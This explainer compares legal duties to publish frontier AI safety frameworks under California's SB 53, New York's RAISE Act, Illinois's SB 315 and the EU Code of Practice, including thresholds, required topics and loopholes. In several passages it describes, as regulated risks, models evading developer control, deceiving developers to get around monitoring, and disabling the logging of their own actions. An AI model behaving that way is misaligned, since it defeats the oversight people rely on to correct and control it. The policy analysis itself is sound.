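# Legal duties to publish frontier AI safety frameworks, and what developers may redact

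## What is a frontier safety framework, and who must publish one?

A frontier safety framework is a document that describes how an AI developer assesses, limits and governs severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California has required the largest developers to publish one since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, most leading developers have promised to write one by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission accepts as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

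Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, certain safeguards must be in place. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model could give real help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a nerve agent. The developer then holds the model back until filters block that kind of help and the developer's computers are secure enough to stop a thief from copying the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces).

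Actual frameworks come close to this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes a threshold from Anthropic's policy about giving people with "basic technical backgrounds" help with weapons, and a similar one from OpenAI's about "novice" actors. OpenAI's policy has two levels, "High", which requires strong safeguards before deployment, and "Critical", which requires them during development, whatever the release plans. Requiring safeguards during development makes sense because someone could steal or misuse a model before its release.

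### From company policy to legal duty

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed in September of that year. In May 2024, at an intergovernmental AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish such policies under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had found twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

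All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to testing models in a way that would bring out their full abilities. METR counted an element if it appeared at all, so the tally is generous.

California's legislature first tried to require much more than publication. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers build in a full shutdown switch, adopt safety protocols before training and hire outside auditors every year, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy think tank. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do instead.

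In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which developers publish information about their systems, and whistleblowers and outside evaluators get enough protection to check it. The report found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency and that key areas remained opaque. It took no position on any bill, but it influenced the next one, SB 53, in which several of the legislature's formal findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word.

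SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the publication duties in July 2025, and in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) he presented them as turning existing voluntary agreements into law. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. METR's counts support the complaint about consistency. The legislators' remedy was to require developers to write, publish and follow a framework covering set topics, while letting each developer choose its own thresholds.

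New York adopted nearly the same law after substantially amending its first version. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025 in a form closer to SB 1047. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would change it in the new year, according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. It replaced the first text with one that follows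 SB 53 clause by clause for long stretches, including the finding about inconsistent voluntary reporting. Illinois has a related law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

The EU's AI Act instead requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves the method largely open. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, that sets out how to do this. One of its three chapters, Safety and Security, commits signatories to writing a framework. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), that chapter concerns only the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk.

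### Which risks a framework has to address

In both states a framework is about "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. It has two parts, and a risk must satisfy both. The first part is the scale of the harm: a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second part is the kind of incident. The model must be doing one of these things:

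- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Secondary accounts are sometimes unclear about this. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, lists the weapons, crime and evasion cases alongside the casualty figure, as if any one of them were enough.

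The statutory definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than a reader might expect. The harm has to arise from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds would not qualify. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere. On its face, the text counts a cyberattack when the model acts without meaningful human supervision, so it seems to exclude an attack that a skilled criminal directs closely, with the model as a tool. Many voluntary policies cover that case. METR describes the usual cyber scenario in them as a model that enables malicious people to automate or enhance attacks. A developer that trimmed its framework to the statutory definition could therefore promise less than it had promised voluntarily.

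The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, without a casualty or dollar figure. In its 2026 notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission describes it as risk of large-scale harm. Its examples include weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The American definition has no counterpart to the last two.

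### Who is covered

All three regimes start with the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in individual arithmetic operations. The American threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold of 10^25.

| | Compute line | Who owes a framework | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | more than 10^26 operations | developers above the line whose corporate group had revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2026 |
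| New York (RAISE Act) | more than 10^26 operations | the same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 |
| EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | more than 10^25 operations, as a presumption | signatories of the Safety and Security chapter; other providers must show compliance in another way | 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

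The two states count later training toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, for the first training run of a general-purpose model. It then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to a score. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the company now has a frontier model. If the first run had used 7 × 10^25, the total would have been exactly 10^26 and the model would not have qualified, because the definition requires more than that amount.

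A company can become a "frontier developer" before it finishes training a model. The term covers a person who has begun to train a frontier model and intends to use that much computing power, so the company in the example is covered from its first day of training if it planned both stages from the start. The position is less clear for a small firm that downloads someone else's very large model and trains it a little further. The definition depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the small firm is not covered, even though the model's total is above the threshold. Neither text expressly covers this case.

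Compute is a rough proxy for danger. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds of this kind "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise lawmakers to include a way to change them. California's process is slow because the state's Department of Technology must first recommend whether to update the definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, and any change then requires legislation. An earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation.

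The duty to publish a framework depends on revenue as well as compute. It applies only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from every line of business across the corporate group counts, so a small frontier laboratory inside a large retailer would qualify. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company with $450 million in revenue in 2026 would not have to publish a framework in 2027, even if its sales doubled that spring.

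A developer above the compute threshold with revenue of $300 million does not have to publish a framework, but it must publish a transparency report. A framework is a standing account of how a company handles catastrophic risk across all its frontier models, and a large developer must publish one whether or not it is about to release a model. A transparency report covers a single release, and the developer must publish it before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The developer can instead include the same information in a longer "system card", the technical document that many companies already issue with a model.

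For the $300 million developer the report is thin. It has to give:

- the company's website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports, and the forms its output can take;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else they did to follow their framework for that model. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, only large developers must provide those summaries, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer gives the impression that every frontier developer must. Smaller developers must still report critical safety incidents and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

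The revenue test is the weakest part of the scheme. The legislature's stated aim was to spare "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations is hardly behind it. Because the test counts revenue and not investment, a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing could train one of the largest models in the world and have to publish only basic details, such as the model's release date and the languages it supports. New York's original test, based on what a company spent on computing, would have covered that laboratory. The legislators seem to have anticipated the problem, since they acknowledged in one finding that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. They also told the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed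 at "well-resourced" developers, a description that plainly fits a laboratory with billions of dollars in capital.

### Who is covered in the EU, and who has signed the Code

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The company in the first example would have crossed the threshold an eighth of the way through its first training run. There is no revenue test, so the developer with $300 million in sales has the same basic duties as the largest developers.

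As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. A signatory does not necessarily have to have a framework, since many signatories are small and the Safety and Security chapter is optional for providers with no systemic-risk model.

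Meta is the most prominent developer missing from the list of signatories, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either. Companies that don't sign the Code must still assess and reduce systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing the Code explains that they must demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means" and report their measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission expects them to explain why those measures are enough, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models for testing, because the AI Office will know less about how those companies work. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep to the Code. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

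So a non-signatory need not produce a document called a framework, but if it has to explain every gap between its own practice and the Code's, it will probably write something similar. Meta has published a framework voluntarily, and if it has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, California requires it to publish one regardless of what it does in the EU.

In the EU, a signatory sends its framework to the AI Office, along with a Model Report on the risks and safeguards of each model. It has to publish only a summarised version, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California and New York, the framework goes mainly on the developer's website.

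### Start dates, and what could still move them

The European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Office can now demand information, order changes and impose fines, but *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission question-and-answer page, still describes these dialogues as the "first tool of choice".

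The EU has since postponed some of the AI Act's other dates, but not those for general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which concern particular uses of AI, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Enforcement for those models began on 2 August 2026.

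On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not repeal any state statute. But SB 53 includes a clause saying it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so an act of Congress could displace the California duty in whole or in part.

New York is meanwhile preparing to apply its law on schedule. The state opened a registration portal for large frontier developers on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in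 the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the responsible office must publish the list of companies that have filed. SB 53 created no such register. Outsiders can often only estimate training compute and, for private companies, revenue, so New York's list should be the first official record of which companies count as large frontier developers.

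## What must a framework contain under California, New York and Illinois law?

Section 22757.12(a) of California's SB 53 lists ten topics that a large frontier developer must cover in its framework, describing its own approach to each. The law does not set a level of danger at which a developer must act, or prescribe any test or safeguard. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same ten topics in almost the same words.

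How much a company must write about each topic is unclear. Read literally, the California text would allow very short answers on most topics, although a court might demand more.

### Standards, thresholds and safeguards

The first item on SB 53's list requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but the law does not name any. A company could write that its safety team reviews the relevant standards every year and adopts the ones it finds suitable, without naming them. It could probably also write that it has found none suitable, since that also describes an approach. The reference to industry consensus may not add much yet, since Bommasani and colleagues found no settled industry norms for transparency in 2025.

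Thresholds matter more, because many of a framework's other promises depend on them. The developer must explain how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It may use several tiers but does not have to. A minimal answer would be that a model crosses the threshold if the company's own experts conclude, after testing, that it could substantially help someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties. Outsiders would struggle to show that a model had crossed this threshold, because it depends on what the experts conclude.

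Even so, three of the twelve voluntary policies that METR surveyed in 2025 set no capability thresholds, and a covered developer with such a policy would presumably have to add some to meet this requirement. A careful developer would also set thresholds for risks other than weapons, since the statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous crime and evasion of control.

Developers must base their safeguards, which the statute calls "mitigations", on the results of those assessments. The law does not say how well a safeguard must work, or require a company to delay a release if its safeguards turn out to be weak. A developer could describe how it applies mitigations by writing that, when a model crosses a threshold, it uses whatever safeguards its safety team considers proportionate. It could also do so by promising not to release the model until its filters block requests about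 nerve agents and an outside firm has tried and failed to break into the servers that store the weights.

### Release decisions, outside testers and updates

The framework must describe how the developer reviews its test results and the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". A single sentence could cover this by saying, for example, that a committee of senior staff looks at both before each decision. The developer does not have to say what result would lead the committee to refuse approval.

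SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but excludes providing one mainly for development or evaluation, so giving outside testers access is not a deployment. The statute does not define "extensively", so developers can decide for themselves what counts in less clear cases. A company that has run thousands of copies of a new model for months to write its software is surely using it extensively, and one where forty researchers try it for a week probably is not.

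Under the item on third parties, a developer only has to describe how it approaches using outside evaluators to assess risks and safeguards. It could write that it decides case by case whether outside experts would be useful. It may also be able to write that it never uses them, though this is less certain. The rules on transparency reports suggest that it can, because a large developer must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the extent may be zero. The bill's history also suggests this. A July 2025 draft would have required annual outside audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols, starting in 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before it passed the bill.

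The framework must explain how the developer revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger a change. The statute separately requires a review at least once a year. The framework must also explain how the developer decides that a changed model differs enough from the original to need a new transparency report. SB 53 requires a new report for every "substantially modified" model but does not define the phrase, so unless a court gives it a fixed meaning, each developer writes the test that determines how often it has to report. For example, a developer could treat a modification as substantial only if it moves the model across a capability threshold, in which case a year of steady improvement below the threshold would require no new reports.

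### Security, incidents, governance and internal use

A developer must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or copying by outsiders or its own staff. For example, it could write that it gives access only to employees who need it, encrypts the files and logs attempts to move them. The law does not specify what kind of attacker these practices should withstand, although stopping a foreign intelligence service requires much stronger defences than stopping a lone criminal. The duty does not cover weights that a developer has already published for anyone to download.

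The framework must also cover how the developer identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents". SB 53 defines four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

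Among critical safety incidents, only the deception case can arise before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a company's best model, the theft would not be a critical safety incident unless it resulted in death or injury. A developer that based its response plan on this definition could leave such a theft out. Under a minimal plan, employees would report suspected incidents to a response team, which would investigate and inform the authorities by the legal deadline.

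Internal governance means the arrangements that ensure the company follows the rest of its framework. Putting one executive in charge, with a yearly report to the board, would probably meet this requirement. The statute does not require this executive to be independent of the teams that build and sell the models, or to have the power to stop a release.

The last topic is catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models. The description must include the risk that a model circumvents "oversight mechanisms". A model that writes code for its developer might switch off the software that records its actions. A developer could write that it monitors the models it uses internally and investigates signs of evasion.

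Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of these internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The public can read how a company says it assesses internal use, while the state receives a summary of the findings. But a developer whose framework commits it to few assessments may have little to send.

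### Would a one-page framework be lawful?

Ten answers of this length would fit on a page. The best argument that such a page would break the law is that all three states define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A protocol is normally a procedure that someone can follow. An employee who read only that the company applies "proportionate" safeguards would not know what to do when a model crossed a threshold. California's Attorney General could argue that the company had published its intentions rather than a protocol.

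That argument seems strong against a one-page framework. It is much weaker against a twenty-page one that describes committees, reviews and escalation procedures without committing the company to a particular threshold or safeguard, because the definition requires procedures but does not require them to be strict.

The duty to comply with the framework also gives developers a reason to write it vaguely. A company that promises to test every model on a named set of questions about weapons breaks the law if it skips the test once, so a cautious lawyer would recommend promising "appropriate" testing, which leaves far more room. But SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so even a loosely worded framework cannot describe procedures that the company does not have.

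The laws leave the substance of a framework open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that this approach relies on companies to design suitable practices because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. This is a reasonable argument against writing tests into a statute. If California had named a particular test in 2025, by the time developers had to use it, the test might have become so easy that dangerous and safe models alike would pass.

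Readers cannot easily compare the frameworks. The California Legislature found that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but a list of topics standardises little more than the headings. Suppose one developer's threshold is a score on a published test and another's is a judgement by its own staff. Both have covered the topic, but a reader cannot tell which company would act sooner. More than a year after SB 53 passed, how detailed a framework should be is still one of the choices California faces in implementing the law, according to Ziosi.

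### "Approaches" in California, "in detail" in New York

Section 1421 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended version that takes effect in January 2027, repeats California's ten topics. Apart from a hyphen and the cross-references, the wording of the ten is identical. The sentence that introduces them is different:

| | What the framework does |
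|---|---|
| California | "describes how the large frontier developer approaches all of the following" |
| New York | "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles all of the following" |

New York's legislators copied long stretches of SB 53 unchanged, so a court there would have some reason to assume they meant something by changing this sentence. "Handles" suggests what a company does about a problem, while "approaches" could cover a general attitude to it. "In detail" is the more important change because it concerns how much the developer has to write.

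A framework might cover the security of model weights only by stating that the company restricts access to staff who need it and reviews its controls regularly. That describes an approach, but it would be hard to call it a detailed account of how the company handles the problem, since it leaves out who grants access, what the company monitors and what happens when someone tries to copy the files.

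In New York, a company that decides case by case whether to use outside evaluators would probably also have to explain what the decision depends on and who makes it.

New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". A developer could therefore break New York law by publishing a framework that is too vague, even if it kept every promise in the framework.

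A developer accused of giving too little detail could reasonably reply that nobody has said how much is enough. Courts may hesitate to penalise a company for misjudging an undefined standard, at least until the state office that administers the law uses its power to write rules. The developer could also point out that the requirement for detail applies only to the description of its practices, not to the practices themselves. A company that does very little to secure its model weights can comply by describing what it does fully and honestly.

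New York's wording probably rules out the one-sentence answers that might pass in California, but it does not require any developer to adopt a stricter threshold or a better safeguard. It also should not be used to read California's law more weakly. California enacted SB 53 six months before New York finished rewriting the RAISE Act, so the later text is poor evidence of what the earlier one means.

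New York's demand for more detail may also affect what developers must do in California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. A company that publishes one framework for all three states will have to include enough detail to satisfy New York. California's Attorney General could then hold the company to those details, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes.

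### What New York first passed

New York's legislature originally worded the requirements for a framework's contents differently. The State Senate's bill required a large developer to have a written "safety and security protocol" in place before deploying a frontier model. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and keep the full version for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

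The protocol covered fewer topics than the current ten. It had to describe the developer's testing procedure in detail, along with reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if the developer carried them out. This wording let a court judge the quality of the protections as well as how well they were described.

The 2026 rewrite extended the requirement of detail from testing to every topic, but dropped the requirement that the protections be reasonable. A developer might, for example, rely on a filter that users can easily get around and describe it accurately over several pages. Under the June 2025 text, the Attorney General could have argued that this protection was not reasonable. Under the amended law, the description would probably satisfy the item on mitigations.

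The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the California and New York bills in July 2025 and took their differences as a sign that the debate over what should come next in AI governance was unsettled. By March 2026, New York had largely adopted California's position.

### What Illinois adds

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House voted 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *IL SB0315*.

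Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same ten topics. It also uses California's introductory sentence, which requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic and does not include the words "in detail". The legislators had New York's finished text to work from, and their law resembles it in other places, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They may have preferred the looser wording, or they may not have thought the difference mattered. A New York developer could cite the Illinois text as a sign that the two phrases are interchangeable, but the argument would be weak because one state's legislature cannot settle what another's meant.

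Illinois developers have longer to prepare. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill, but the final Act delays only some of the duties.

Unlike the framework duty, the Illinois subsection on transparency reports has no delayed start, and it requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks. Read literally, the text requires a large developer releasing a model in 2027 to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because companies of this size will already have frameworks for California. Morrison Foerster advises developers to review the materials they prepared for California or New York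 and make sure they are up to date.

Illinois adds a requirement that the summaries in large developers' transparency reports be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The framework itself does not have to be machine-readable. A researcher could use software to collect the summaries from every developer and see, for example, which releases had no outside evaluation. The Act does not set a common template, so each company could organise its data differently.

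The annual independent audit, which also starts in 2028, could affect what developers write more than any other change. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that contains the ten topics, so someone outside the company will have to decide whether, for example, a one-sentence account of internal governance is enough.

Illinois also lets a developer declare that it will follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own requirements, if the state's emergency management agency has designated it as equivalent. The Illinois clause refers to compliance with "this Act" as a whole, while New York's comparable clause covers only incident reporting.

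To qualify, the federal regime must have equivalent or stricter rules on incident reporting and audits, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act. None of these conditions expressly mentions a published framework. A developer might argue that a federal regime with confidential safety plans qualifies, and that it therefore no longer has to publish anything on the Act's ten topics. Illinois could answer that the Act deems a developer compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal requirements, so a federal regime with no duty to publish cannot replace the Illinois duty to publish.

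## What does the EU Code of Practice ask for, and how does it compare?

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the American laws because it requires developers to justify their safety frameworks as well as describe them. A signatory with a systemic-risk model must define measurable levels of risk, explain why using those levels keeps risk acceptable, and forecast when its models will reach the next level. Signatories also promise not to release a model whose risks they have judged unacceptable.

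### A voluntary way to meet a binding duty

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 does not require a written framework. The framework, the Model Report and the internal governance requirements come from the Code, according to METR's (2026) comparison of the American and European rules.

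Article 55 largely leaves open how companies comply. The Code gives its signatories a detailed procedure, and the European Commission expects them to face less paperwork and legal uncertainty than if they complied another way. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the text that companies sign, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore find that a company followed every measure and still failed to reduce a serious risk. That case would be awkward to bring because the Commission endorsed the Code, so a dispute over whether the company followed the measures seems more likely. A signatory that skips a measure may still satisfy Article 55 another way,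 but it cannot cite the Code as evidence. The Act also accepts compliance with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

The Code repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", which it defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether a company uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer. A signatory that promises "appropriate" testing has therefore promised testing that is good enough for that purpose, and the AI Office can dispute whether it is. This leaves signatories less room than the state laws do.

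### The four risks that every signatory must consider

Every signatory must assess each of its systemic-risk models for four risks, which Appendix 1.4 of the Code defines:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model enables, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for someone who wants to make a weapon;
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
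- cyber offence, in which a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, in which a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Unlike the state laws, the Code defines cyber offence in a way that clearly covers a model that only helps, for instance by finding vulnerabilities for a criminal who directs every step. The Code also has no casualty threshold, so a signatory cannot dismiss a scenario by arguing that it would probably kill only 30 people.

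Under the Code, signatories must also look beyond these four risks for other dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A company could probably use these conditions to exclude many of the examples for a given model.

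### What Measure 1.1 requires in the framework

Measure 1.1 requires the framework to contain a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, including steps it has planned but not yet taken. It also requires several more specific items.

The company must first decide when to test. Full evaluations are slow, so the Code also requires signatories to run quicker checks throughout a model's life. These checks can be automated and need not meet the standards for a full evaluation. The framework must describe and justify the points that trigger them. For example, the company might run a set of hacking problems each time it doubles the computing power used in training, and again before it gives the model access to the internet. It would have to explain why testing at every doubling is frequent enough, perhaps by showing that its earlier models never went from harmless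 to dangerous within a single doubling.

The most important part of the framework is its risk tiers. For each of the four risks, Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for developers to adapt, suggests a cyber tier that a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A higher tier uses 40-hour challenges. If the company's model had already reached the eight-hour tier, the framework would need the 40-hour tier or a higher one. For other risks, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

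The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and systemic risk overall, is acceptable, and why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. The second part is hard to show. For the eight-hour tier, for example, the company would have to argue that a model below that level adds little to what criminals can already do, and that the company's safeguards would hold once a model passed it.

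The decision must include a safety margin, because the company's testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or users may find a way round its filters. A company that doubts its own testing might treat a model as having reached the eight-hour tier once it could solve six-hour challenges.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding or recalling the model, and it must add safeguards and reassess the risks. Neither California nor New York makes a release depend on such a finding.

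The framework must describe, at a high level, the safeguards the company would need for each tier. In METR's sample, a company that expects to reach the eight-hour tier must secure the model's weights against most malicious attackers before development begins. Before release, it must verify the identity of customers who want advanced hacking help and monitor how they use the model. The 40-hour tier requires defences against sophisticated state-level attackers.

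The company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, it might give a 10% chance of reaching the 40-hour tier within three months, 50% within eight months and 90% within two years. If defences against state-level attackers take 18 months to build, the company and the AI Office can both see from this forecast that the company will probably need them before they are ready. This forecast may be the most useful item in Measure 1.1, but the American laws don't require anything like it.

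The framework must state whether governments or other outside actors have a say in the decision to proceed, and by what process. A company can answer that they have no say. METR explains that, under separate rules, signatories should engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. A company can also go without evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

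The framework must also allocate responsibility for systemic risk. Under the arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient, a board committee oversees the risks, the executives who run research or products manage them, and an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors the process. An internal auditor or similar official advises the board on whether the arrangement works. By contrast, California would probably accept a single executive who both builds the models and manages their risks. The last item Measure 1.1 requires in the framework is a description of how the company will update it.

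The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could set their tiers at very different levels, each with a plausible justification, and the AI Office would have to judge which was good enough. This is a weakness because there is no agreed method for turning a score on hacking challenges into an estimate of harm. METR similarly notes that test scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. Even so, the AI Office can ask a signatory to defend its reasoning, while a state attorney general may have no reasoning to examine.

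### Model Reports, requests and deadlines

A framework describes how a company treats its models in general, and a Model Report applies that framework to one model. Before releasing the hacking model in the EU, the company must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. The company records in the Model Report the results, a detailed justification for releasing the model, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

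The Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model scored low on a hacking test, for example, a reader could probably tell from the samples whether it was unable to solve the problems or refused to try. The report must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the following six months.

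Under Measure 10.1, the company must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and give them to the AI Office on request. It must also keep track of its key decisions, but need not compile them until asked. The Office can also ask for more random samples, which would help if the first five looked suspicious.

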